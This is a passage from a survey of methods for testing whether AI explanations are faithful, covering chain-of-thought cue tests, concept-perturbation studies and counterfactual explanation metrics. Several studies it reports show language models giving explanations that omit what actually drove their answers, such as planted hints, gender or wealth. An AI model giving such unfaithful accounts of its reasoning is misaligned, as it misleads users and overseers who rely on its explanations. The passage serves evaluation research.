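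The result also depends on which cues the tester chooses. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Planted cues are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it may answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter.

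### Comparing the concepts cited with the concepts that matter

A cue test measures only the influence of a cue that the tester added. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test the influence of concepts already in a question. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of runs and cited age, skills and personal traits. When Matton and colleagues swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70% of runs, yet none of its explanations mentioned gender.

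To apply this idea to a whole dataset, a second language model lists the concepts in each question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The explained model answers each version 50 times. Matton and colleagues then compute two numbers for each concept:

- The causal effect is the KL divergence between the answers to the changed and original questions, averaged over the changes.
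- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and changed questions.

A question's causal concept faithfulness is the correlation, across its concepts, between a concept's effect and the share of explanations that cite it. It is 1 if the share rises in proportion to the effect, and negative if explanations mostly cite concepts with smaller effects.

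One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. One man asks for help with measurements while the other checks the oven. Each cell gives the causal effect, followed by the share of explanations that cite the concept:

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37; 100% | 0.03; 100% | 0.03; 55% |
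| The event they signed up for | 0.04; 2% | 0.03; 0% | 0.03; 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28; 2% | 0.64; 0% | 0.03; 10% |
| Reported faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cite what the men were doing, but the men's wealth affects its answers far more, so its score is negative. GPT-3.5 has a high score even though its explanations almost never mention wealth, which has the second-largest effect on its answers. A reader worried about bias needs the individual numbers, because the correlation can be high even when the explanations omit an influential factor such as wealth.

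For Claude, all three effects are 0.03, so a correlation computed from these rounded figures would be undefined. Matton and colleagues can still report a score of 0.45 because they use a statistical model that pools information across questions. Pooling makes the estimates more stable, but here the score must come largely from other questions and from small differences lost in rounding. Its 90% interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00.

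On 30 questions from Turpin and colleagues' social bias task, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. GPT-3.5 scored highest on both, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that the older model's explanations were more faithful.

Answers to individual questions are more informative than the scores because they show which influences the explanations omit. Both GPT models usually declined to choose between the men at the bake sale and cited the question's ambiguity. When the rewritten question left out the men's wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models decline when a question mentions social identity, an influence the explanations leave out. In a medical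 question about a cheerleader who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less.

The accuracy of these estimated effects depends on the quality of the rewritten questions. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, and acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Because KL divergence is never negative, the effects of incidental rewording also tend to add to a concept's score instead of cancelling out. The comparison with paraphrases that Yang and colleagues proposed would help here too. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tests medical explanations, deletes the relevant text instead of having a model rewrite it, and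 checks whether the answer changes. This avoids rewriting errors, but may leave unnatural text and misses effects too small to change the answer.

### Altering the written reasoning

If a model uses its chain of thought to reach an answer, changing the chain should often change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a model with 175 billion parameters in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it, replaced it with rows of dots, or inserted a mistake.

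In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The answer changed when the reasoning did, so the model was evidently using the reasoning.

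Each task's score was the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points at which the reasoning was cut or a mistake was inserted. Algebra problems scored 0.44 for cuts and 0.52 for mistakes, while easy science questions scored only 0.02 and 0.07. The model answered 96% of the easy questions correctly with or without a chain of thought, so it had little need for one.

If a model's answer stays the same after part of its written reasoning is removed or a mistake is inserted, the model can reach that answer without the original text of that part. This doesn't show that the reasoning misdescribes how the model first reached its answer. The model might have followed the same steps without writing them down. It might also have corrected the inserted mistake, which would leave the answer unchanged, just as ignoring the reasoning would.

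Replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over answering immediately, which suggests that the benefit of a chain of thought doesn't come only from extra computation. Paraphrasing the reasoning left performance about the same, which counts against the idea that its wording carries hidden information. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. These results are from 2023, before current reasoning models.

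More recent tests insert new text into a model's reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) requires that the model's reasoning, explanation and answer support the same conclusion, and that inserted reasoning influence what follows. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln", which reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely mentioned these thoughts when explaining their answers. Qwen3-235B disclosed an extreme instruction of this sort only 17.9% of the time. So a chain of thought can strongly affect an answer even when the model's later explanation omits it.

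### Leaving something out or getting it wrong

The cue test and the tests that alter reasoning can disagree about the same text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that they disagree because the cue test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any short text has to omit much of what a network computes, and it may omit the cue.

In the main experiments on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the cue test. But replacing the failed chains with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The reasoning therefore often affected the answer even though it didn't mention the cue.

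They also measured how much of the cue's influence passes through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the cued answer given the original question x and its chain of thought c, and let x′ and c′ be the versions with the cue. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

Suppose p(x, c) is 0.10. If adding the cue while keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If removing the cue while keeping the reasoning the model wrote with the cue present gives 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30. For the professor cue, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models and on all three tasks, even though the reasoning didn't mention the cue.

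This is good evidence that such reasoning affects the answer. But a cue can influence the answer through the reasoning, by leading the model to make a misleading case for the cued answer. That reasoning would still not help someone tell whether the professor's opinion changed the answer.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the cue. If c of n samples mention it, this is

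1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. With the professor cue, one model approached 0.9 at k = 16, which Zaman and Srivastava interpret as a sign of incompleteness. But the formula can only rise or stay level as k grows. If 5 of 100 samples mention the cue, the chance is already 59% at k = 16, and a figure of 0.9 requires a rate of only about 13% per sample. A user normally sees one explanation, not the best of 16. More samples helped little with the two less conspicuous cues in the small models, which shows that the wording of the cue matters but not why.

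Their judge was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions of the cue it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the tests that alter or remove reasoning on only the chains that contained none of the cue's words, and reached the same conclusions.

### Checking the tests against known answers

When two tests disagree, a case where the faithful explanation is already known can help show which test is right. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such cases by changing what a model knows, a method they call Causal Diagnosticity. For example, suppose a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then asked whether the tower is in Europe. The answer is "yes" with or without the edit, but the explanation "it is in Rome" matches the edited knowledge and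 "it is in Paris" doesn't. A good test should score the first explanation higher.

A metric's diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that it ranks correctly, so guessing without ties would score 0.5. The benchmark has four tasks: fact-checking, analogies, counting objects, and questions that require combining several facts. These are the results for metrics that apply to chains of thought, with Qwen-2.5 (7 billion parameters) first in each cell and Gemma-2 (9 billion) second:

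| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Combining facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting reasoning short | 0.75; 0.42 | 0.50; 0.30 | 0.47; 0.29 | 0.49; 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82; 0.28 | 0.55; 0.55 | 0.43; 0.27 | 0.52; 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Inserting mistakes | 0.49; 0.41 | 0.58; 0.60 | 0.58; 0.42 | 0.44; 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56; 0.56 | 0.56; 0.51 | 0.61; 0.58 | 0.51; 0.54 | 0.55 |
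| CC-SHAP | 0.56; 0.60 | 0.32; 0.94 | 0.54; 0.51 | 0.49; 0.54 | 0.56 |

CC-SHAP compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. The abstract of Zaman and Srivastava's EMNLP paper calls replacement with dots the best method overall, but the detailed scores in their preprint don't support this. The method does very well on fact-checking with Qwen but much worse than guessing with Gemma, and its average is below 0.5, the level of guessing. Paraphrasing is the most consistent method, with scores significantly above 0.5 in five of eight cases, but it is only slightly better than guessing. No method significantly beat guessing on questions that require combining facts.

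Metrics that only give a pass or a fail did far worse. Replacing the reasoning with dots scored 0.82 on fact-checking with Qwen when the metric measured changes in probability, but 0.01 when it only recorded whether the answer changed. This is most likely because both explanations usually got the same verdict, so the metric couldn't rank them. A cue test, which checks whether explanations mention inserted words, scored zero throughout, probably for the same reason. This suggests that cue tests are poor at comparing two explanations of one answer, though they may still be useful for other purposes.

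The known answers are only as reliable as the edits. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model predicted the wording of the supposedly faithful explanation better than that of the other one. It did so nearly always for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies. This makes CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 on analogies hard to interpret, and if that task is excluded, paraphrasing has the highest average. Most of the explanations were also written for the benchmark rather than generated by the models being tested.

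### Weak cues and changeable answers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that tests like these check for failures but don't measure how much an explanation tells people about the model. An explanation that omits a planted cue may still accurately describe how the model would treat other cases. The paper proposes measuring how much explanations help to predict a model's answers. A later section covers this approach.

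It also objects that cues change frontier models' answers less and less often, which leaves testers with fewer cases to score. If a cue changed only 1% of the answers to Young's 498 questions, his faithfulness rate would rest on about five cases. This was not yet a problem for the models he tested. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newest, switched to the target answer in 44.6% of runs with a cue, more than any other model. But his cues were unusually explicit, and subtler ones might have had less effect.

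In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for the explanations language models give of their own answers. One reason is that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. If a model answers A in 70% of runs and B in the rest, two runs on the same question will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). They add that trivial changes such as removing a comma can alter an answer, and that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training.

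These are strong reasons to distrust a test that compares one run before a change with one run after it. They don't rule out tests that compare many runs, as Matton and colleagues do, and measure how much harmless rewording changes the answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves recommend accounting for both variation between runs and variation caused by rewording.

### Which internal variable was responsible

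Even a perfect text-level test wouldn't show what happens inside the network. When an explanation omits a cue, the cue may or may not have affected the computation that produced the explanation. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) patches activations to test whether the same ones matter for both the answer and the explanation. But such an overlap alone would not show that those activations carry the cue.

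Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a stricter standard. An experiment on a particular variable should include a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about that variable. Only the difference counts as evidence:

specificity = (effect of the real intervention) − (effect of the control).

The right control depends on the claim. If a few components seem to carry the cue's influence, the control is a set of other, equally important components of the same kind in the same layers. If copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation, the controls are activations copied from a run with a different cue and from a neutral run. If a direction in the activations predicts which option the cue named, the control is a direction fitted the same way to shuffled cue labels.

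Eftekharizadeh tested the reasons models give by adding a sentence to reasoning questions stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models explained their answers, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert in three of the four models tested, and 6.4% did in the fourth.

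In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.95). Editing the activations along it changed the next-word probabilities in the model's explanation more than editing along a random direction with similar geometry. Directions fitted to shuffled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of it didn't depend on the cue's identity. The result therefore failed the standard, although many researchers would take the first two findings as evidence that the explanation used the cue.

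None of the methods passed in the three main models. The fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, and the experiment changed both the cue and whether the cue agreed with the answer. Eftekharizadeh therefore leaves open whether explanations use the cue. If a control fails, the experiment has not established that explanations use the cue through the tested pathway, but the information could still travel by another route.

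## Checking that a counterfactual changes the decision and stays close

Querying the model once with the changed input shows whether a counterfactual explanation reverses the decision. Many other changes may also reverse it, so a tester also needs to know whether the method has picked a good one. Most methods look for the changed input closest to the original.

### Searching for the nearest input

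Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treated the search as an optimisation problem. For an original input x and a desired output y′, they look for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the explained model and d is a distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the original. They solve the problem, increase λ, and solve it again until the output is close enough to the target.

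In the loan example, the applicant's score is income plus 1.1 × savings, both in thousands, which gives 50 + 1.1 × 10 = 61. Approval requires 81. Suppose only savings can change and distance is the size of the change. With λ = 0.1, the best solution adds 14.0 to savings, for a score of 76.5. With λ = 10, it adds 18.1, for a score of 80.95. The score approaches 81 from below as λ increases, so a tester should run the model on the final counterfactual instead of assuming it passes.

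If only one feature changes, the applicant needs either 20 thousand more in income or 20 / 1.1 = 18.2 thousand more in savings. If distance is the total change in both features, the savings option is the nearest counterfactual. Splitting the change between the two would require a larger total, because a thousand of savings adds more to the score than a thousand of income.

### How the distance decides the answer

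A different distance gives a different answer. If d is the sum of squared changes, large changes become disproportionately expensive, and the nearest counterfactual adds 9.0 to income and 10.0 to savings. The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it varies between people. Suppose this is 15 for income and 5 for savings. The income option then has a distance of 20 / 15 = 1.3 and the savings option 18.2 / 5 = 3.6, so income is now nearest. A rise of 18.2 in savings is the more unusual change because most people's savings differ by much less than that.

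Wachter and colleagues found a similar effect in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average first-year grade. These are the answers for two of the students:

| Distance | White student, grades 3.7, exam 48.0 | Black student, grades 2.4, exam 28.5 |
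|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | Grades −1.6, exam 45.9 | Grades 4.8, exam 29.4, white |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | Grades 3.5, exam 33.1 | Grades 2.6, exam 35.7, white |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | Grades 3.7, exam 32.4 | Grades 2.4, exam 35.8, white |

Without scaling, the search tends to change grades, which span only a few points, and returns an impossible negative average. Using the sum of absolute changes as the distance leaves grades unchanged, because minimising that sum tends to change few features. The search also treated race as a number at first and returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, so Wachter and colleagues ran it once for each race and kept the closer result.

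The counterfactuals for black students also changed their race, which is evidence that the network used race. Those for white students didn't, but this is not evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions. A nearest counterfactual gives one set of changes that would be enough to change the prediction, and it can leave out other features that matter.

In image recognition, the same kind of search can produce adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to many pixels that alter the model's answer but are barely visible to people. These counterfactuals are valid and extremely close to the original image, but people learn almost nothing from them, so checking closeness is not enough without also checking realism.

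### Scoring a set of counterfactuals

One counterfactual may ask for something the applicant can't do, so some methods offer several. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE and a set of scores for comparing it with others. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ of an input x, the main scores are:

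- Validity = (distinct counterfactuals that get the desired decision) / k
- Closeness = −(1/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x)
- Sparsity = 1 − (number of feature changes in the whole set) / (k × number of features)
- Diversity = the average of dist(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all pairs

For numerical features, the distance between an input and its counterfactual is the average change across features, after dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD). For categorical features such as occupation, the distance is the share of features whose values differ. Mothilal and colleagues average this share over the counterfactuals generated for an input and subtract the result from 1 to get closeness.

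Suppose a method gives the loan applicant three suggestions: an income of 70 with savings of 10, an income of 50 with savings of 28.2, and an income of 60 with savings of 15. The third scores 76.5, which is too low for approval, so validity is 2/3. The suggestions make four of six possible changes, so sparsity is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33. If distance is the total change, the suggestions are 20, 18.2 and 15 from the original. Closeness is the negative of the average distance, −17.7. The distances between pairs of suggestions are 38.2, 15 and 23.2, and diversity is their average, 25.5.

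The third suggestion is the closest only because it changes too little to flip the decision. Without it, closeness would fall to −19.1, so including failures can make a method look better. But if failures are excluded, a method that succeeds only for applicants near the decision boundary will have a good average. Mothilal and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared DiCE with an older method for linear models by averaging only over inputs for which the older method had returned a full set of counterfactuals.

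DiCE searches for the whole set of counterfactuals at once and rewards diversity directly. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 for duplicates and 0.75 when D = 1. DiCE also stops penalising a counterfactual once the model's output is safely past the threshold, because aiming for an approval probability of 1 would lead to larger changes than the applicant needs.

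On four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, almost all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even in sets of ten. On the bail data, most of the ten counterfactuals from the next best method were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's sets were up to 11 times as diverse as those of the simpler methods, but further from the original inputs. No method can maximise both diversity and closeness, because a set can't spread out while every member stays as close as possible to the same input.

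### A nearest-neighbour stand-in for a user

Mothilal and colleagues also wanted to know whether counterfactuals help people guess what the model would do with similar inputs. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of human participants. The classifier is trained on only the original input and its counterfactuals, and it gives any new input the decision of whichever of these is closest. They based its score on how well its decisions matched the explained model's on 1,000 random inputs at each of three ranges around the original.

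With at most ten counterfactuals, the stand-in was about as accurate as LIME, a method that fits a linear model to 5,000 samples around the input. In most settings, the stand-in was better than LIME at identifying inputs that would get the desired decision.

But the stand-in can penalise the closest counterfactuals. Given that the model refuses our applicant with an income of 50 and would approve an income of 70, it puts the cut-off halfway, at 60. It would then approve someone with an income of 65 and savings of 10, whom the model refuses. A needlessly large counterfactual, with an income of 90, would put the cut-off at 70, which is correct. A person told that 70 would have been enough would probably take 70 as the cut-off, so the stand-in doesn't match how a person would reason here. Mothilal and colleagues accept that it can't replace experiments with people.

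### Comparing methods on the same terms

Closeness scores from two papers are not comparable if one uses total change and the other divides by MAD. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) presents a software library that runs 11 counterfactual methods on the same datasets and models and evaluates them with the same measures. Researchers can add their own methods and compare them with the existing results. A shared benchmark makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't establish which distance is right for a given use. In the loan example, a method that always recommends savings is best under one distance and worst under another.

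### Why a valid counterfactual may not last

A validity test covers only the model as it is on the day of the test. Mothilal and colleagues assume that the model stays the same, but a lender may retrain it before an applicant has saved the money needed to meet the counterfactual. The nearest counterfactuals are especially vulnerable because they lie right on the decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary can reverse the decision.

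A simple measure of robustness is the share of retrained models that still give the promised decision:

robustness = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[fⱼ(c) = y′],

where f₁ to fₘ are the retrained models and 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lender retrains the loan model on five samples of data, and the weight on savings comes out as 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The applicant who raises savings to 28.2 gets a loan from only the last three models, for a robustness of 0.6. Raising income to 70 has the same robustness.

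To satisfy all five models, the applicant needs to increase either income by 22 or savings by 24.5. Income is now the nearer option, even with total change as the distance, because only the weight on savings is uncertain. Making a counterfactual robust therefore makes it less close and can change which advice is best. The score depends on which retrained models the tester tries, and testing five models trained on similar data may give little evidence about whether the advice would still work if the lender changed its policy.

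Small changes to the input can also alter the advice. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, treat this as a matter of fairness: similar people should get counterfactuals that change similar features by similar amounts. One way to measure it is

instability = d(c(x), c(z)) / d(x, z),

where x and z are two similar inputs and c(x) and c(z) are their counterfactuals. Suppose the loan model ignores savings above 28, and the method changes one feature at a time. Our applicant, with an income of 50, would need savings of 28.2, so the method has to recommend 20 more income. Someone with an income of 50.5 and the same savings can succeed with 17.8 more savings. The two people differ by 0.5 and their counterfactuals by 37.3, so the instability is about 75.

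A single pair of applicants who get different advice is not enough to show bias, although Ezzeddine and colleagues say that such differences indicate it. Two very different changes can be almost equally close, and a tiny difference between the applicants then determines which one the method reports. Giving both applicants several options would reduce this problem. A consistent pattern in which one group gets more demanding advice would be evidence of bias.

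An auditor who looks for such a pattern can also be deceived. Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that a developer can train a model so that its counterfactuals look equally demanding for two groups but become much less demanding for one of them after a slight change to the input. The trick works because many methods improve a candidate step by step and can get stuck far from the nearest counterfactual. The developer can train the model so that a search starting from the real application gets stuck, while a search starting from a slightly altered application finds a nearby solution.

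Repeating the search from several random starting points, as Wachter and colleagues do, should make this kind of manipulation harder. But a search shows only that a change of a certain size would reverse the decision. It can't rule out a smaller change unless it covers every possible input or comes with a mathematical guarantee.

### When language models write their own counterfactuals

A user can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested such self-generated counterfactuals in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), using tasks with few enough possible inputs to list them all. Seven models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from age and education (1,920 combinations), whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its size and numbers of rooms and floors (1,600), and whether a patient had heart disease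 from four measurements (1,936).

Mayne and colleagues first recorded each model's decision on every combination, so they knew the nearest counterfactual exactly. Then they asked the model to revise each input so that its decision would change. In a separate run, they asked for the smallest such revision and told the model how they would measure its size. To check validity, they looked up the model's earlier decision on the revised input. The model had made that decision in a fresh conversation, so its previous answer could not influence it.

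Distance here is the average change across features, with each change divided by the feature's full range. For example, DeepSeek-R1 70B changed a house of 8,000 square feet with one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors to one of 2,000 square feet with one bedroom, two bathrooms and two floors. The distance is (0.63 + 0 + 0.67 + 0.33) / 4 = 0.41. The excess distance is this number minus the distance to the nearest counterfactual, so if the nearest one were at 0.05, the excess would be 0.36.

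In a summary of the study, Mayne illustrates why the excess matters with a model that would change its assessment of a patient from high to low risk if blood pressure fell from 135 to 110. A counterfactual of 80 is valid, but a doctor would learn much less about the model from it than from 110.

The figures below are averages over the seven models. In each cell, the first is for any revision and the second for the smallest revision:

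| Task | Validity | Excess distance of valid answers | Exactly the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1%; 36.3% | 0.13; 0.02 | 8.5%; 18.1% |
| House prices | 95.6%; 19.6% | 0.36; 0.03 | under 0.1%; 12.4% |
| Heart disease | 97.9%; 27.1% | 0.36; 0.02 | 0.1%; 14.4% |

Across all three tasks, the models found a nearest counterfactual in 2.9% of cases when asked for any revision and 14.9% when asked for the smallest. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

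The high validity in the first condition is not good evidence that the models understood their own decisions. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest possible house, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. That answer would work for almost any model that predicts higher prices for bigger houses. A useful control would have another model write the counterfactuals. If these were equally valid, the result would not require self-knowledge.

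In the second condition, most revisions were too small to change the decision. The low excess distances also make the results look better than they are, because they leave out these failures. Many of the revisions that worked started near the decision boundary, where a small change is enough. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure how far the failed revisions fell short.

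The pattern held when they reworded the request in 20 ways, used a temperature of 1 instead of 0, or measured distance in three other ways. (The results for the different distances appear under house prices, but one row is identical to the income results, so the label may be wrong.)

### Why the models miss their own boundaries

Mayne and colleagues considered three explanations for the failed counterfactuals. One was that the models have no stable decision boundary to find. To test this, they reworded the income question in 50 ways and collected Llama 3.3 70B's decisions for each version. The decisions were stable except close to the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings.

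Another possible explanation was that the models couldn't calculate the distance. In a separate test, they had to pick the closest of four houses to a given one. The three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time, and the other four were right 58% to 72% of the time. Poor arithmetic may therefore have held back the weaker models, but o3 scored 100% on this test and still produced valid minimal counterfactuals in just 32% to 50% of cases.

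They favour the explanation that the models don't try to predict their own decisions. They read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of thought about house prices and found no attempt to do so. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive, as if somebody else would be judging the revised house. They then gave it a six-step plan that included proposing at least five revisions, predicting its own answer to each and adjusting accordingly. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. Failing to try therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the model still did badly when it tried and was often wrong about what it would answer.

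### Results from other tests

All seven models are old by late-2026 standards. Later studies of self-generated counterfactuals use different tests, so their results don't show whether newer models would do better on this one.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models could edit a text so that they would classify it differently. On film reviews, validity rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship with general ability, but they tested only fairly large models. Film reviews are also easier, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" is often enough to change the classification. Since nobody can list every possible review, Kalyvas and colleagues could measure how close an edit was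 to the original but not how much closer it could have been.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to list the words behind its decision and then change only those. This usually kept the edited text closer to the original. They conclude that it lowered validity, but in their detailed results validity was higher than with the basic prompt in 11 of 20 settings. Validity was lower for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, so the drop may be specific to stronger models.

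In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to change medical exam questions so that a specified different answer would be correct. Of 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) were valid. In one valid attempt, raising a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg doubled the correct heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In a failed attempt, the model changed a man in the question to a woman but gave the same answer as before. This test is harder than reversing a yes-or-no decision because the target was the first different option on the list, which a small change might not reach, and an automated judge also had to find the change medically plausible.

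In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) also found that models often failed to give the intended prediction on their own counterfactuals, even when they were not asked for the smallest change. The near-perfect validity on income, houses and heart disease may therefore be partly due to how easily a large change reverses those decisions.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may need training that rewards them for predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tried something similar. They used the results of counterfactual experiments to train models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour. The two trained models predicted the effects of planted cues substantially better than the base model. This is encouraging, but finding the smallest edit that works is harder than predicting the effect of an edit somebody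 else chose.

A simpler remedy is to check the counterfactuals by running the model on them. *Mind the Gap* (Randl et al., 2025) had models write several candidates at a high temperature and tested each until one changed the decision. If a model succeeds in 25% of independent attempts, ten attempts give a 94% chance of at least one valid counterfactual (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The check makes the explanation valid even if the model has no insight into its own decisions. A program can then make the successful candidate closer to the original input in small steps, checking after each one until the decision reverts.

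## Checking that a counterfactual is realistic and true to the model

A counterfactual can reverse the decision with the smallest possible change and still describe a case that hardly ever occurs. In the loan example, the counterfactual with the smallest total change leaves income at 50 thousand and raises savings to 28.2 thousand. But savings there are typically a fifth of income, so most people who earn 50 thousand have about 10 thousand saved, and perhaps one heir in the lender's records has 28.2 thousand. Someone with typical savings gets a loan at an income of about 66.4 thousand and savings of 13.3 thousand, but that takes a total change of 19.7 thousand instead of 18.2 thousand, so a search for the smallest change doesn't return it.

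### Near inputs and adversarial examples

Attackers who want to fool a classifier run almost the same search. An attack called DeepFool moves an input x by

−f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖² × ∇f(x),

where f is the model's score minus the threshold and ∇f is its gradient. For our applicant, f is −20 and the gradient is (1, 1.1), so the attack adds 9.0 to income and 10.0 to savings. The method of Wachter and colleagues gives the same answer when distance is the sum of squared changes. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that this agreement holds, with suitable settings, wherever a model is roughly linear. They also found that a method for realistic counterfactuals and an attack with natural-looking inputs have the same objective if both use the same generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling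 the data. Requiring realism therefore doesn't separate explanations from attacks.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally equivalent and say they differ in what the features mean to people. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that an adversarial example must also be misclassified, so a classifier that was always right would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. On this view, our applicant with savings of 28.2 is an adversarial example if such a person would default. The definition is sensible but hard to apply to the strangest inputs, which may have no true label.

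Freiesleben also explains why the search so often finds misclassified images. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart. A nearby input that the model labels differently is therefore likely to fall outside the training data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. The problem is milder for tables with a few meaningful columns.

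### Distances, densities and outliers

The simplest realism check is whether each value lies within the range seen in the data. Ezzeddine and colleagues combine it with an outlier test. The range check alone is not enough in the loan case, where an income of 50 and savings of 28.2 are each ordinary but rare in combination.

Another common score is the distance to the nearest real example with the desired decision. Suppose the lender has approved four people, with incomes and savings of (68, 16), (70, 14), (75, 12) and, for the heir, (50, 30). The savings counterfactual (50, 28.2) is 1.8 from the heir, while the income counterfactual (70, 10) is 4 from its nearest neighbour. The income option therefore looks less realistic, but only because the heir is an unusual applicant who happens to be close to the savings option. Averaging the distance over all four approved applicants reverses the ranking,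 with 26.9 for the savings option and 14.8 for the income option.

Average distance to the approved applicants is a misleading measure of realism when those applicants form separate groups. If half of them earn 70 and half earn 150, an income of 110 is on average 40 away from theirs, even though nobody earns it. An income of 70, which half of them earn, has the same average distance.

Density estimates avoid this by measuring how crowded the region around the counterfactual is, but they require choosing how much to smooth the data. With too little smoothing, only exact copies of past applicants look realistic, and with too much, even counterfactuals in the gap between the groups do. The choice matters more as features are added, because each applicant then has fewer close neighbours.

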